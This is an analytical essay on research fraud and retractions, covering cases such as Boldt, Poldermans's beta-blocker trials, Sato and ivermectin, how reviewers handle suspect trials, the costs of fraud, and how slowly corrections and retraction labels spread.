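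No journal had retracted the seven trials when Zarychanski's team excluded them. According to MDedge, this was because they dated from before 1999, the cut-off for the misconduct investigation, and not because anyone had cleared them. The University of Giessen, where Boldt had worked earlier, later investigated his older research. As a result, *Anesthesiology* retracted a 1991 paper of his in 2015, according to Retraction Watch's *Three more retractions for former record-holder Boldt, maybe more to come* (2015).

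### Poldermans and beta-blockers before surgery

Surgery strains the heart, and in the 1990s many doctors hoped that starting patients on beta-blockers, which slow the heart, before an operation would prevent heart attacks and deaths. The most encouraging evidence came from the DECREASE studies, led by Don Poldermans at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam. The first, published in 1999, had only 112 patients but reported a very large benefit. Poldermans also chaired the group that wrote the European Society of Cardiology's 2009 guideline. It recommended starting beta-blockers in patients with known heart disease and before high-risk operations, and considering them before intermediate-risk ones.

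Erasmus dismissed Poldermans in November 2011. Its investigators could find no patient forms for one study and only half the forms for another. They concluded that a third study's committee for judging patients' outcomes had not existed, and that hospital records did not confirm many of the reported heart attacks. They described the data of a fourth study as fictitious. Poldermans expressed regret but said his failings were unintentional. The investigators looked back only ten years, so they never examined the 1999 trial.

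In 2013 a group of British cardiologists pooled the nine relevant trials outside the DECREASE series. Of 5,264 patients who started a beta-blocker before surgery, 162 died within about a month, compared with 129 of 5,265 who received a placebo. That is a 27% higher risk of death, or about six more deaths per 1,000 patients. The drugs reduced non-fatal heart attacks by 27% but increased strokes by 73%.

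The two DECREASE trials that tested the same question had a combined risk ratio of 0.42 (0.15 to 1.23). Adding them to the other nine trials by the inverse-variance method gives the risk ratio of about 1.21 in the table. They have only about 5% of the weight, but with them included, the increase in deaths is no longer statistically significant.

The DECREASE trials influenced the guideline more than this weight suggests. The DECREASE researchers claimed to have started the drug weeks before surgery and adjusted the dose gradually. Supporters of the drug could dismiss the harm seen in POISE, the largest of the other trials, because doctors in that trial gave a fairly high dose two to four hours before the operation. The Rotterdam investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the dose adjustments DECREASE reported.

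The objection about POISE still has some merit, because almost all the evidence of harm comes from that one trial. It accounted for 129 of the 162 deaths in the beta-blocker group and 97 of the 129 in the placebo group. The other eight trials together had 33 deaths with beta-blockers and 32 with placebo. The cardiologists replied that the dose in POISE was roughly equivalent to an ordinary daily dose of the standard tablets, but they accepted that anyone who rejected the trial would have too little evidence to decide either way.

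The guideline remained in force during this argument. The European Society of Cardiology defended it as the joint work of many experts who had used studies from several countries. In August 2013 the society and its American counterparts stated that doctors should not routinely start beta-blockers before surgery. A new European guideline followed in August 2014, almost three years after the dismissal. It said only that doctors may consider starting the drugs in certain higher-risk patients, and it advised against high doses without gradual adjustment.

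#### Estimates of the deaths

The same cardiologists estimated that abandoning the guideline could prevent up to 10,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom. They calculated this from 47,286 deaths within 30 days of about 2.5 million operations of high or intermediate risk. If starting a beta-blocker raises the risk of death by 27%, not starting one lowers it by 21%, which would prevent about 9,900 of those deaths.

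That calculation assumes that all those patients started a beta-blocker because of the guideline. Many doctors didn't follow it, and some patients were already taking the drugs, for whom the trials provide no estimate. If only a fifth of the patients had started the drugs, the same method would give about 2,400 deaths. Even if all of them had, the confidence interval would run from about 500 to 17,500 deaths. The method also assumes that the effect in POISE applies to operations and doses unlike those in the trial.

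In January 2014 two of the cardiologists published an estimate of up to 800,000 deaths across Europe in five years. The *European Heart Journal* soon took the article down because nobody had peer-reviewed it. It is plausible that the guideline increased deaths, since it recommended the treatment and the best available trials show harm. How many deaths it caused would depend mainly on how many patients started the drugs because of it, which is unknown.

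It is also unclear how many of the deaths would be due to the suspect research. Doctors were interested in the treatment before DECREASE, and the 2009 guideline pooled the trials, including POISE. It concluded that the effect on deaths was neutral and gave priority to the reduction in heart attacks. Without the DECREASE trials, the panel might have been more cautious, but nobody can say by how much.

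### Sato and broken hips

Yoshihiro Sato studied people at high risk of falling after a stroke or because of Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. Few other researchers ran fracture trials in these patients, so a dozen fairly small trials by Sato, with 3,182 reported participants in total, could dominate the evidence. One review of fracture prevention included only his trials. Another, on vitamin D in Parkinson's disease, based its conclusions almost entirely on four of them.

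Avenell and colleagues assessed 32 reviews and guidelines and judged that 13 would probably change without Sato's data. These included five of the nine that were guidelines or reviews written to inform them, and eight of the other 23. A 2007 US government review relied only on Sato's trials for its claim that bisphosphonates prevent fractures in patients at high risk of falling. The American College of Physicians then cited four of those trials in its guideline.

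The often-quoted total of 1,158 citing publications is less informative. It is the sum of the 12 papers' separate citation counts, so an article that cited three of the trials counts three times, and the number of distinct publications must be smaller. The finding of only one reassessment among 68 publications by 2018 doesn't have this problem, because Avenell and colleagues checked each publication individually. They did not write to the authors, some of whom may have looked into the matter and published nothing. (In a later trial, the team emailed authors who had relied on Sato's work.)

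The vitamin K meta-analysis, the one publication that was corrected, had raised doubts about its result from the start. In 2006 it noted that three of the trials came from a single centre, where patients broke their hips far more often than those in other trials, and it repeated the calculation without those three. The estimated benefit was still large, but the confidence interval now ran from a 95% reduction in hip fractures to a 74% increase. With Sato's data removed, almost nothing was known about whether vitamin K prevents broken hips.

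The review reported both results, and its conclusions were somewhat cautious. The Japanese osteoporosis guideline cited the favourable result without the caveat. Any reviewer can group trials by author or research centre in this way and check whether the result changes when a whole group is left out, without accusing anyone of fraud. But the test helps only if the review's users read more than its headline figure.

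### Ivermectin

Researchers were much faster to challenge suspect trials of ivermectin, a drug against parasites that some doctors promoted as a treatment for Covid-19. In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his colleagues posted a preprint, a paper released before peer review, which reported about 90% fewer deaths with the drug. Two meta-analyses published in the summer of 2021 included the trial and concluded that ivermectin cut deaths by more than half.

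Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, had meanwhile found copied passages in the preprint and numbers that contradicted its data file. The file was online behind a password, 1234, which he guessed. Other researchers then found dozens of apparently duplicated patients. The website that hosted the preprint withdrew it in July 2021, eight months after it appeared. Elgazzar complained that he had not had a chance to respond first. A revised version of one of the meta-analyses appeared early in 2022, and in it the trials at low risk of bias gave a risk ratio for death of 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66). That spring the large TOGETHER trial reported that ivermectin did not keep patients with early Covid-19 out of hospital.

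Sato's critics waited about ten years for the first retractions, and Fujii's about twelve. The ivermectin case moved faster partly because of the pandemic, when thousands of people were reading every new trial of the drug. Access to the data probably mattered just as much. Carlisle later examined trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, and judged that 44% contained false data when he could see individual patients' records, compared with 2% when he had only summary tables. The gap is exaggerated because he sometimes asked for the records when he was already suspicious, but duplicated patients are almost impossible to see in a table of averages.

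Correcting the ivermectin evidence quickly was also easier because no single author had dominated the subject for years. Other trials existed or were under way, so reviewers who removed the suspect ones could still pool the rest.

### What to do with a fabricator's unretracted papers

A reviewer who finds an unretracted trial by Boldt or Sato has to decide whether to use it, and retraction status is a poor guide. Lyu and colleagues cite a test in which assessors applied INSPECT-SR, a checklist for judging whether a trial is trustworthy, to 95 trials from Cochrane reviews. The assessors had some concerns about 24 of the trials and serious concerns about six. Only two of those 30 had a retraction or an expression of concern.

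#### The case for excluding them all

Carlisle argued for leaving out all of Fujii's trials because Fujii's data were statistically implausible across a large body of work and his results differed systematically from other researchers'. The University of Giessen similarly regarded anything with Boldt's name on it as unreliable, according to Retraction Watch's *Now, 240*. That article counted 240 retractions, including one of a paper from 1987. At the hospital in Ludwigshafen where Boldt later worked, investigators found no patient records for most of his studies, and found evidence of fraud where records did exist.

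When every paper by a fabricator that could be checked has proved unreliable, the unchecked ones are unlikely to be much better. Many escaped retraction because they predated an investigation's cut-off date or because the records had disappeared. Reviewers who accept such papers reward a fabricator for losing the data. In 2018 one journal instead retracted its remaining papers by Fujii, citing the impossible distributions and his institutions' inability to vouch for the data (*Retraction notice to "Treatment of postoperative emetic symptoms with granisetron"*).

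Excluding a trial can make sense even when a reviewer is not very suspicious of it. In the earlier example, two genuine trials each had a standard error of 0.10, and a third reported a log risk ratio 0.50 away from the truth. One way to measure the accuracy of a pooled effect is its expected squared distance from the true effect.

| | Third trial honest | Third trial fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Include it | 0.0033 | 0.0300 |
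| Leave it out | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

The reviewer gains 0.0017 by including the trial if it is genuine and loses 0.0250 if it is fabricated, so leaving it out is better on average when the chance of fabrication exceeds about 6%. That threshold would be higher if the invented result were closer to the truth, but the chance of fabrication in a known fabricator's papers is usually far above 6%.

#### The case against

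Some of the papers may be honest. Boldt was one of several co-authors on many of the trials, and a colleague may have collected the data. The committees that investigated Stapel found no fraud in eight of the 18 theses he supervised. Patients in a genuine trial accepted its risks so that others could learn from the results. Co-authors also have an interest in not losing sound work to someone else's misconduct.

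Publishers have to consider fairness too. Springer Nature told Retraction Watch that *Intensive Care Medicine* had retracted nine of Boldt's articles in 2011 but left others in place because its investigations were inconclusive (*The new retraction record holder is a German anesthesiologist, with 184* (2023)). The University of Giessen later recommended retracting every article he was responsible for. Retracting a paper makes a public statement about its authors, so a publisher needs good grounds. A reviewer only has to decide whether the data are reliable enough to pool, and can reasonably exclude a paper that the journal has not retracted.

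A more serious difficulty is that exclusion gives reviewers discretion. A reviewer who dislikes a result could find reasons to doubt its authors and exclude it. It is also hard to decide how far exclusion should extend to co-authors. Investigators examined Iwamoto's papers because he had often worked with Sato, and many of them proved unsound. But most of a fabricator's co-authors have done nothing wrong, and excluding all of their independent work would discard a great deal of good evidence.

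#### A workable rule

Reviewers can avoid most of these problems by deciding how to treat such authors before they look at the results. If an inquiry has found that someone repeatedly fabricated data, the main analysis should leave out every trial that person led or supplied data for, unless an independent party has checked the original records. Reviewers should individually assess trials on which the person was a minor co-author. The review should list the excluded trials and give the result with them included, so readers can see how much the exclusions change it. Zarychanski's team did this for deaths in the starch review, then left Boldt's trials out of every other analysis.

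When there are serious doubts about a trial but no finding of misconduct, a reviewer can set it aside while waiting for answers. A Cochrane review on preventing falls after a stroke did this with two of Sato's trials, listing them as awaiting assessment before any journal had retracted them. *Top-cited scientists linked to quarter of retracted RCTs* (Chipman, 2026) describes proposals to review a suspect author's whole output at once, which would spare each review team from investigating the same person separately.

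## Field-wide effects: later research, funding and patients

Before a fraud is exposed, other scientists spend time and money following a false lead. Afterwards, the scandal can discredit the whole field, and some of them abandon sound work as a result. Excluding everything by the fabricator's co-authors would also discard sound work.

In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and his colleagues reported in *Science* that they had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat and extend the work, an effort that the stem cell researcher Robert Lanza later called a "wild goose chase". The journal retracted the paper within a year. According to *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014), South Korea then cut its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some scientists elsewhere left the field. The discredited paper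 had also pointed towards a useful way of obtaining stem cells, from eggs that develop without sperm, but researchers did not explore it for several years.

A shrinking field is therefore not always a loss. Physicists who gave up on Schön's molecular transistors were right to stop.

### Comparing a field with controls

Fields grow and shrink for many reasons, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the retraction. For the retracted papers themselves, they can compare each one with matched papers, as Kühberger's team did. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) matched papers more closely by also requiring the same number of citations up to the retraction, and found 651,829 controls for 5,256 retracted papers.

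Researchers measure damage beyond the retracted paper by making a similar comparison for other papers on its subject. Suppose those papers averaged 10 citations a year before the retraction and 8 after it, while controls on other subjects went from 9 to 8.1. The controls lost 10% without any scandal, so the related papers should have fallen to 9 anyway. The loss linked to the retraction is the remaining one citation in nine, or 11%.

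Azoulay and his fellow economists did this for 1,104 biomedical papers retracted by 2009. They found related articles with a PubMed search function that relies heavily on subject keywords. Professional indexers assign these keywords, so authors could not distance their papers from a scandal by choosing different ones. The team kept only articles that had appeared before the retraction and shared no author with the retracted paper. The controls were the articles printed immediately before and after each related article in the same journal issue. This gave about 60,000 related articles and 110,000 controls.

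The model was

expected citations in a year = exp(b × related × after + age + year + article)

where "related" is 1 for related articles and 0 for controls, and "after" is 1 from the year after the retraction. The other terms allow for the article's age, the calendar year and how often people usually cite that article. The estimate of b was −0.059, and 1 − exp(−0.059) is a loss of 5.7%.

| Outcome | Change relative to controls |
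|---|---|
| Citations of the retracted papers | −69% |
| Citations of related articles, all retractions | −5.7% |
| – retracted results still valid (plagiarism, publisher's error) | +4%, not significant |
| – retracted results in doubt | −8.7% |
| – retracted results invalid | −6.2% |
| – invalid because of deliberate deception | −7.8% |
| – invalid because of honest error | No fall |
| New articles on the subject each year | −27% |
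| Money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | −74% |

The last four rows cover only the 589 retractions that left a paper's results invalid, or slightly fewer.

A 5.7% loss of citations per article is small, but a retracted paper had about 60 related articles, and Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the average field lost 75 citations in all. The decline had not begun before the retraction, which makes it less likely that these fields were already going out of fashion. The loss kept growing for ten years afterwards.

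The estimate for new articles is less precise than the one for citations, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 39%. The 74% fall in funding partly reflects the fall in papers, because a grant counted towards a field only if it led to a related paper within three years. If a scientist kept a grant but used it to study something else, the field's total fell even though the NIH had withdrawn nothing. The figure therefore doesn't show that the NIH cut its support by three quarters.

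### Stigma or good judgement?

In the study, related articles lost citations after retractions for fraud but not after retractions for honest error. The retracted results were worthless in both groups, so a scientist who cared only about the evidence had the same reason to be wary. Azoulay and colleagues take the difference as a sign of stigma, with scientists fearing for their own reputations if they stayed in a tainted field. However, the difference is only just statistically significant, with an interval from under 1% to about 17%.

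Academics' citations of the related articles fell by about 5%, while citations from papers with an author at a private company hardly changed. This difference further supports the explanation that academics were protecting their reputations, since company scientists presumably care less about their standing among academics and more about whether a product will work.

Another explanation is that people who learn of a fraud may reasonably suspect more fraud in the same field, whereas a contaminated sample in one laboratory gives them little reason to doubt the others. The academics also kept citing related papers that a patent had cited, perhaps because doing so felt socially safer or because they saw the patent as independent evidence that the work was sound.

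The changes in citations also suggest that scientists used some good judgement. Citations fell by 14.8%, more than twice the average, for related articles that had cited the retracted paper, which were the most likely to depend on it. Citations to older articles that the retracted paper had cited rose by 6.1%, perhaps because researchers returned to earlier work they still trusted. Azoulay and colleagues accept that they cannot separate stigma from learning. Their results make it plausible that scientists abandoned some sound work, but don't show how much of the work lost in the 27% fall in new articles was sound.

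After a retraction, distrust also extends to the authors' earlier papers. *The Retraction Penalty*, a study of the Web of Science, found that when the authors had not reported the problem themselves, each of their earlier papers lost an average of 0.091 citations a year compared with controls. With about 26 earlier papers per author, that adds up to 2.4 citations a year, close to the 2.9 lost by the average retracted paper. The figures don't separate fabricators like Sato, for whom this distrust is justified, from honest co-authors, whom it harms.

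### The 2016 study that found no spillover

By contrast, Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues (2016), in *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact*, found that retractions did not reduce citations to related papers. They started with 2,659 retracted papers from all disciplines. For each one, they picked the earliest paper that had cited it and the paper that shared the most references with it, and matched both to controls with similar citation histories. After the retraction, the citing papers and their controls both received a median of 5 citations. The papers with shared references received a median of 5, and their controls 4. The retracted authors' most frequent collaborators also did no worse than their controls.

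The team also tested whether retractions made a topic less popular. It used a Granger test to check whether a topic's past retraction rates improved forecasts of its share of all publications. For most of the ten topics, the retraction rates did not improve the forecasts, and where the test was significant, the effect was close to zero.

These results don't contradict the 5.7% fall, because the design could hardly have detected it. A fall of that size turns 5 citations into 4.7, which would barely move a median. Shuai and colleagues followed one or two related papers per retraction, while Azoulay's team followed about 60. Shuai and colleagues also pooled every cause of retraction. More than a quarter of the retractions they classified were for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and Azoulay's team found no loss in the group that contains most such cases. The ten topics included "protein",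 "gene" and "cancer", which are too broad for any plausible number of retractions to reduce scientists' interest in them.

The 2016 study matched on citation history, which Azoulay's team did not do, and its results are good evidence that the typical neighbour of a retracted paper does not suffer large losses. Azoulay's study is better evidence on small losses concentrated around frauds.

### Does the harm grow after attention has passed?

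*Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* makes a much stronger claim. It linked 39,449 retracted papers to the papers that cited them, to the papers citing those, and so on for six steps, and followed papers published by 2013 for ten years. It defines the harm to a citing paper in a given year as

harm = 1 − (the paper's citations) / (average citations of comparable papers)

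where comparable papers come from the same journal and field and appeared within a year of it. The median harm among direct citers rose from 10.7% in the second year after publication to 40.1% in the tenth. The study calls this "attention escape": universities and journals mostly judge recent papers, so the damage appears when nobody is looking any more.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion. A few papers receive a large share of all citations, which pulls the average well above what an ordinary paper gets. Azoulay's control articles, which had nothing to do with the retractions, averaged 12.2 citations, but their median was 4. Under the formula, an article with the median count would show 67% harm. The 2025 study compares papers within one journal and field, where the gap between average and median is probably smaller, but the formula is still biased toward finding harm.

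The median harm can also rise over time without any retraction. For example, five ordinary papers in one journal might receive 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 citations in their second year. The average is 4 and the middle paper has 3, so the median harm is 25%. In their tenth year, they might receive 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8. The average is then 2 and the middle paper has 1, so the median harm is 50%. In the study, at least a quarter of the direct citers received no citations in year ten, which is common for old papers.

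The harm also appeared to increase with distance, reaching 41.7% in the second year for papers six steps away. A chain of six citations reaches a large part of the scientific literature, so papers at that distance probably resemble ordinary ones. This is a likelier explanation for the increase than fraud doing the most harm to the papers furthest from it. If so, the measure would give roughly 42% for papers in general, and papers that cited retracted work directly did better than average. Testing the study's claim would require calculating the same measure for papers that cited sound research of the same age and prominence.

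Even a real shortage of citations would show only that other scientists paid a paper little attention, not whether its findings were wrong. Retractions among the citing papers are a more direct sign of trouble, but an ambiguous one. *Patterns of retractions from 1981-2020* (Sharma, 2020) found that in about a quarter of 12,231 retraction records, at least one citing paper had also been retracted. This figure may exaggerate how much retracted papers affect later work, because even a much-cited paper is counted if just one of the papers citing it was retracted. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (Sharma and Khurana, 2025) instead counted individual citations to papers retracted for plagiarism or fake peer review. Only 1.6% of citations to the plagiarism papers and 2.4% of those to the fake peer review papers came from papers that were later retracted, and more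 than one in eight of these were self-citations.

### Patients in the trials

Following a false lead can also put patients at risk. In *Retractions in the medical literature*, Steen (2011) started with 788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2010 and kept the 180 that reported new research on people or fresh human tissue. In those studies, 9,189 patients received treatment. Another 851 studies of the same kind cited at least one of the 180, and 70,501 patients received treatment in them.

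Steen's larger number includes patients from every study that cited a retracted paper, whatever the reason for the citation, though people often quote it as the number of patients endangered by bad research. Some doctors may even have enrolled their first patients before the retracted paper came out and added the reference while writing up their results. Steen found that 93% of the citations were related to research, but that describes the kind of publication and doesn't show that the retracted paper was a reason for the trial.

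To establish that, someone has to read the stated reasons for each trial, as Avenell's team did for the trials that cited Sato. Nobody has done this for Steen's 851 studies.

The smaller number has a different problem because it relies on the patient counts reported in the retracted papers, and a fabricator may have invented patients. Steen found that studies retracted for fraud reported treating more patients on average than those retracted for error, as one would expect if some of the patients were invented. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* gives a newer count of 21,369 patients in 164 retracted studies, which has the same weakness.

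Steen calls his figures conservative because they cover only published clinical studies. They leave out patients outside trials whose doctors followed a false result, and in cases like Poldermans's these patients could far outnumber those in trials. The figure of 70,501 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of patients at risk.

### The grant money

In *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (2014), Stern, Casadevall and colleagues estimated how much the NIH had spent on fraudulent papers. They examined 291 American papers published between 1992 and 2012 and retracted for misconduct, nearly all for fabrication or falsification. To calculate the cost of each paper, they divided the total of every grant it acknowledged by the number of papers that grant had supported, then added up the results. A $2 million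 grant that supported ten papers would add $200,000 to the cost of each.

They could trace NIH money for 149 of the papers. The average cost was $392,582 and the total about $58 million, roughly 0.01% of the NIH's budget over the period. They also tried less favourable assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|
| The 149 papers with traceable NIH money | $58 million |
| All 291 papers, at the average for those with complete funding records | $124 million |
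| The full value of every grant that contributed to any of the papers | $2.3 billion |
| Only 1% of misconduct is ever detected | $12.4 billion |

Stern and colleagues say the last figure is about 1.5% of the NIH budget, but it is 2.7% of the $451.8 billion they give for that budget without adjusting for inflation. The figure is also a guess, because nobody knows how much misconduct goes undetected.

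All four figures cover only the fraudulent research. They exclude investigations, and a single one at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute cost more than $500,000, which is more than the average retracted paper cost. The larger omission is the money other scientists spent on research that relied on the retracted papers. Stern and colleagues did not try to measure it but wrote that it might exceed the cost of the papers. For example, if each of the 291 papers had led just two other laboratories into a fruitless project that cost as much as the average paper, those laboratories would have wasted twice as much as was spent on the papers.

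## How long corrections take, and trials of telling authors

Other laboratories can stop spending money on a false result only after they learn it is false. First, someone has to complain, a journal or university has to investigate, the journal has to publish a notice, and databases have to label the paper. The scientist planning the next experiment then has to see the label. If a review has already pooled the paper's numbers, the review's authors and editors have to correct it too. Researchers have measured delays or losses at most of these steps.

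### From complaint to notice

Xu and colleagues found that the median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months among the 1,330 retracted trials in VITALITY, but a quarter of the trials took more than seven years. Journals initiated 85% of the retractions and the trials' authors only 9%.

The median probably understates how long correction takes. It leaves out trials that journals are still investigating and trials that nobody has reported. Recent trials also lower it, because any trial published in 2022 and retracted before the study's last search, in November 2024, was retracted in less than three years. In Fairhurst's older sample, the median was about five and a half years.

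Counting from publication also combines two delays: the time until someone noticed a problem and the time the journal then took to act. The notices on Zatollah Asemi's papers came an average of five years after publication, according to Retraction Watch. His case also illustrates the second delay. In 2026, seven years after his critics reported the papers, 41% of them still had no notice. Some of those may be sound, but readers cannot tell which ones an editor has examined and cleared.

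The delay varies widely between publishers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared 46,087 retractions and found a median delay of 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, 558 days at Elsevier, 643 at Springer Nature and 940 at Wiley. At PLoS, an open-access publisher, the median was 1,568 days, or more than four years.

These figures are a poor measure of each publisher's diligence. Nearly all of IEEE's retractions concern conference papers, and 9,526 of its 10,094 notices gave little or no information, so its speed is little guide to how long it takes to investigate invented data. PLoS most often cited concerns about data and duplicated images, which critics may spot only years later. A publisher that investigates complaints about old papers will also have a longer median than one that ignores them.

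A notice that gives no reason is of limited use to reviewers, who need to know whether the data were false or the authors had plagiarised their introduction. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), recommendations from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), points out, however, that a publisher may need a university's consent before it can share a finding of misconduct. If a journal has closed and nobody has taken responsibility for its articles, there may be no way to publish a notice.

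### Where labels get lost

After a retraction, the publisher has to add a retraction label to the paper's web page and PDF and send an updated record to the databases that list it. Those databases supply records to library search tools and reference managers. The label can be lost in any of these transfers.

Some retracted papers are not marked as retracted even on publishers' own websites. Hsiao and Schneider describe a check of 150 retracted papers in which 132 of the PDFs were labelled as retracted, and 109 of 148 papers had a link to the retraction notice. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that more than 20% of the full texts on publishers' sites had no retraction mark. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* gives results for the same 150 papers in six databases.

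| Database | Retracted papers it listed | Labelled as retracted |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 150 | 150 (100%) |
| Ovid Medline | 150 | 150 (100%) |
| Web of Science | 138 | 82 (59%) |
| Scopus | 146 | 73 (50%) |
| PsycINFO (psychology) | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| CINAHL (nursing) | 23 | 0 |

A nurse who searched only CINAHL would have seen no label on any of the 23 papers.

*Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023) made a larger comparison by merging the retraction lists of Scopus, Web of Science, Retraction Watch and Crossref, a non-profit that registers permanent identifiers for publications. For 21% of the 49,924 records, at least one source listed a retraction and another did not. Scopus had no retraction label on 32% of the records it covered, Crossref on 7% and Web of Science on 4%.

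Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a database should not label a retraction notice as a retracted paper, and 59 of the 201 records the researchers examined by hand were notices. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* also found low agreement among 11 databases, covering 85,392 records. *Identification of retracted publications and completeness of retraction notices in public health* looked up 441 retracted papers in 11 resources. According to Library Learning Space (2024), fewer than half had consistent retraction labels across the databases.

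Even a correct retraction label can be easy to miss after a bulk download. In a comment below the Asemi article on Retraction Watch, a reader described 47 papers by another author that an Elsevier journal had retracted in 2025. The papers' web pages, PDFs and individual citation files showed the retraction. But when the reader downloaded all 47 records from Web of Science at once, the words "Retracted Article" appeared only in the article-type field, and the reference manager EndNote gave no alert. This is one person's experience with one batch of papers, but systematic reviewers routinely download records in bulk.

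### Open data and the NISO recommendations

Until September 2023 nobody had a complete public list of retractions to check references against. Publishers had registered about 14,000 retractions with Crossref, while the Retraction Watch database contained about 43,000. Crossref (2023) put the combined total at around 50,000, so its own records lacked about seven in ten. It had removed its fee for registering retractions in 2020, but many publishers still didn't report them. LSE's *Making retraction data freely accessible* (2023) explains that developers could not build reliable tools on such incomplete data.

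Crossref then bought the Retraction Watch database and made it free to use. It paid $175,000 at first and agreed to pay $120,000 a year, rising by 5% annually, for an initial five years. The total is about $840,000, roughly the cost of two of the fraudulent NIH-funded papers in the previous section. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* notes that some reference managers, including Zotero and EndNote, had already integrated the data. Free access made this possible for any journal, database or researcher. At Cochrane, for example, Grohmann, Acuna and Bero set out to find the reviews that retracted studies may have distorted, in *Developing Methods for Identifying Retracted Studies affecting Systematic Reviews*.

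Under the NISO recommendations, approved in June 2024, publishers should put "RETRACTED:" at the start of a retracted paper's title, so that the label stays with the record when someone downloads or cites it. The colon distinguishes the label from an ordinary use of the word "retracted" in a title. Publishers should also watermark the PDF, link the paper and the retraction notice in both directions, make the notice free to read, and send machine-readable updates to every database that received the original. Databases should then display the label and pass it on.

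NISO's recommendation on dependent papers is more cautious. The publisher should, "where appropriate and feasible", inform the people responsible for work that relies heavily on the retracted paper, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data. They then decide what to do.

All of this is voluntary. The recommendations would also have done only a limited amount for Asemi's papers, because most of the notices on them were not retractions. Even under the new recommendations, publishers don't generally change the title or watermark the PDF for an expression of concern. Some of the other notices may not be covered at all, since the recommendations exclude corrections and similar notices. The 47 papers that lost their visible labels in a bulk download were retracted a year after NISO published its recommendations, so at least one large database was still passing on records in the old way.

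### Emails to the authors of reviews and guidelines

Even a complete list of retractions and good labels on retracted papers help only authors who check them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier. Other researchers had cited 212 of them (53%) a year or more after the retraction. In 24 citations that the study confirmed, no author mentioned the retraction, and in 15 the authors relied on the retracted paper's results. Twenty-four citations are too few to estimate a rate, but the findings agree with the larger citation studies.

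One remedy is to tell authors directly about the retractions. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, using 27 retracted trials by Sato's group. They found 88 publications that cited the trials as evidence without acknowledging the retractions. These were 70 systematic reviews and 18 guidelines, according to The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers* (2023). Two researchers independently assessed each publication and judged that the findings of 45 would probably change without the retracted trials, 39 of them substantially.

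Two of the 88 publications had a correction before the emails went out, which left 86. From September 2020 the team sent up to three monthly emails with details of the retracted trials, stopping when someone replied. For each publication, the team chose at random whether to email only the contact author or the journal's editor as well. If a publication had more than one author, the team also chose at random whether to email just the contact author or up to three authors.

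| Who received the email | Publications with a reply |
|---|---|
| Contact author only | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Up to three authors | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| No editor | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Editor included | 23 of 44 (52%) |

(The last two rows add up to 88, so they appear to include the two publications that already had corrections.)

Writing to more authors probably made a reply more likely, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference in reply rates, calculated from the counts, is about 1 to 43 percentage points. Including the editor made no clear difference. Overall, messages about 44 of the 86 publications got a reply.

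Few of the replies led to a correction, and a year after the emails only nine publications had one. The chance of a correction did not change with the number of people emailed or the likely effect on the findings, though with nine corrections the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The result is still discouraging, because one would hope that authors whose conclusions depended on false data would be the quickest to act.

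Avenell and colleagues had no group that received no email, so their study can't show how many of the nine corrections would have happened anyway. It also concerned only one research group's trials, and some of the reviews were 17 years old when the emails arrived. People who had published a review recently might respond better. Even so, about nine in ten publications were still uncorrected a year after three emails to the right people, and most journals do less than that.

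### The RetractoBot trial

The second trial was far larger and measured new citations. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre used RetractoBot, a program that finds authors who have cited a retracted paper and emails them about it. They randomly assigned 7,958 retracted articles from PubMed to a notification group and 7,963 to a control group. The program emailed citing authors only about articles in the notification group, and only if their addresses were public.

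The program sent 246,749 deliverable emails in January and early February 2024, about 31 per retracted article. The researchers waited three months before counting citations, because the emails could not affect manuscripts already in press. They then counted new citations of the retracted articles from May 2024 to May 2025 and removed a few outliers from each group.

The estimated effect was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041), where 0 means no difference. The trial used a negative binomial model, which normally gives effects on a log scale. On that scale, the result means 0.7% fewer citations, with an interval from about 5% fewer to 4% more. If the figure is instead a difference in citations per article over the year, the lower limit would mean one citation avoided for every 18 retracted articles. On either reading, the trial rules out a large average benefit.

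The emails may still have influenced the people who read them. They went to authors who had already cited the retracted article, while new citations can come from anyone. Suppose earlier citers would write a tenth of the new citations, and the emails stopped half of those. Total new citations would then fall by only 5%, which the trial could not reliably distinguish from no effect. Some authors had probably also cited articles in both groups, and an email about one retraction may have led them to check their other references. DeVito and colleagues suggest that warnings in reference managers may already be reducing citations, which would leave fewer for the emails to prevent.

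The emails also asked recipients whether they had known about the retractions. Of the 15,667 who answered, 80.6% had been unaware of any of them. That supports the view that most authors who cite retracted papers don't know about the retractions, but only about 6% of the emails were answered, and people who were surprised by the news may have been more likely to answer. According to the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot*, the trial's plan includes a second follow-up at 24 months, which could show whether an effect emerges slowly.

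### Why a warning doesn't repair an old paper

An author who learns about a retraction while writing can delete the reference or explain the problem. Repairing a published review takes much more work. Someone has to find which calculations used the retracted trial, repeat them without it and decide whether the conclusions still hold. The journal has to assess and publish the correction, and databases have to link it to the review. If a guideline used the review, its panel has to reconsider the recommendation.

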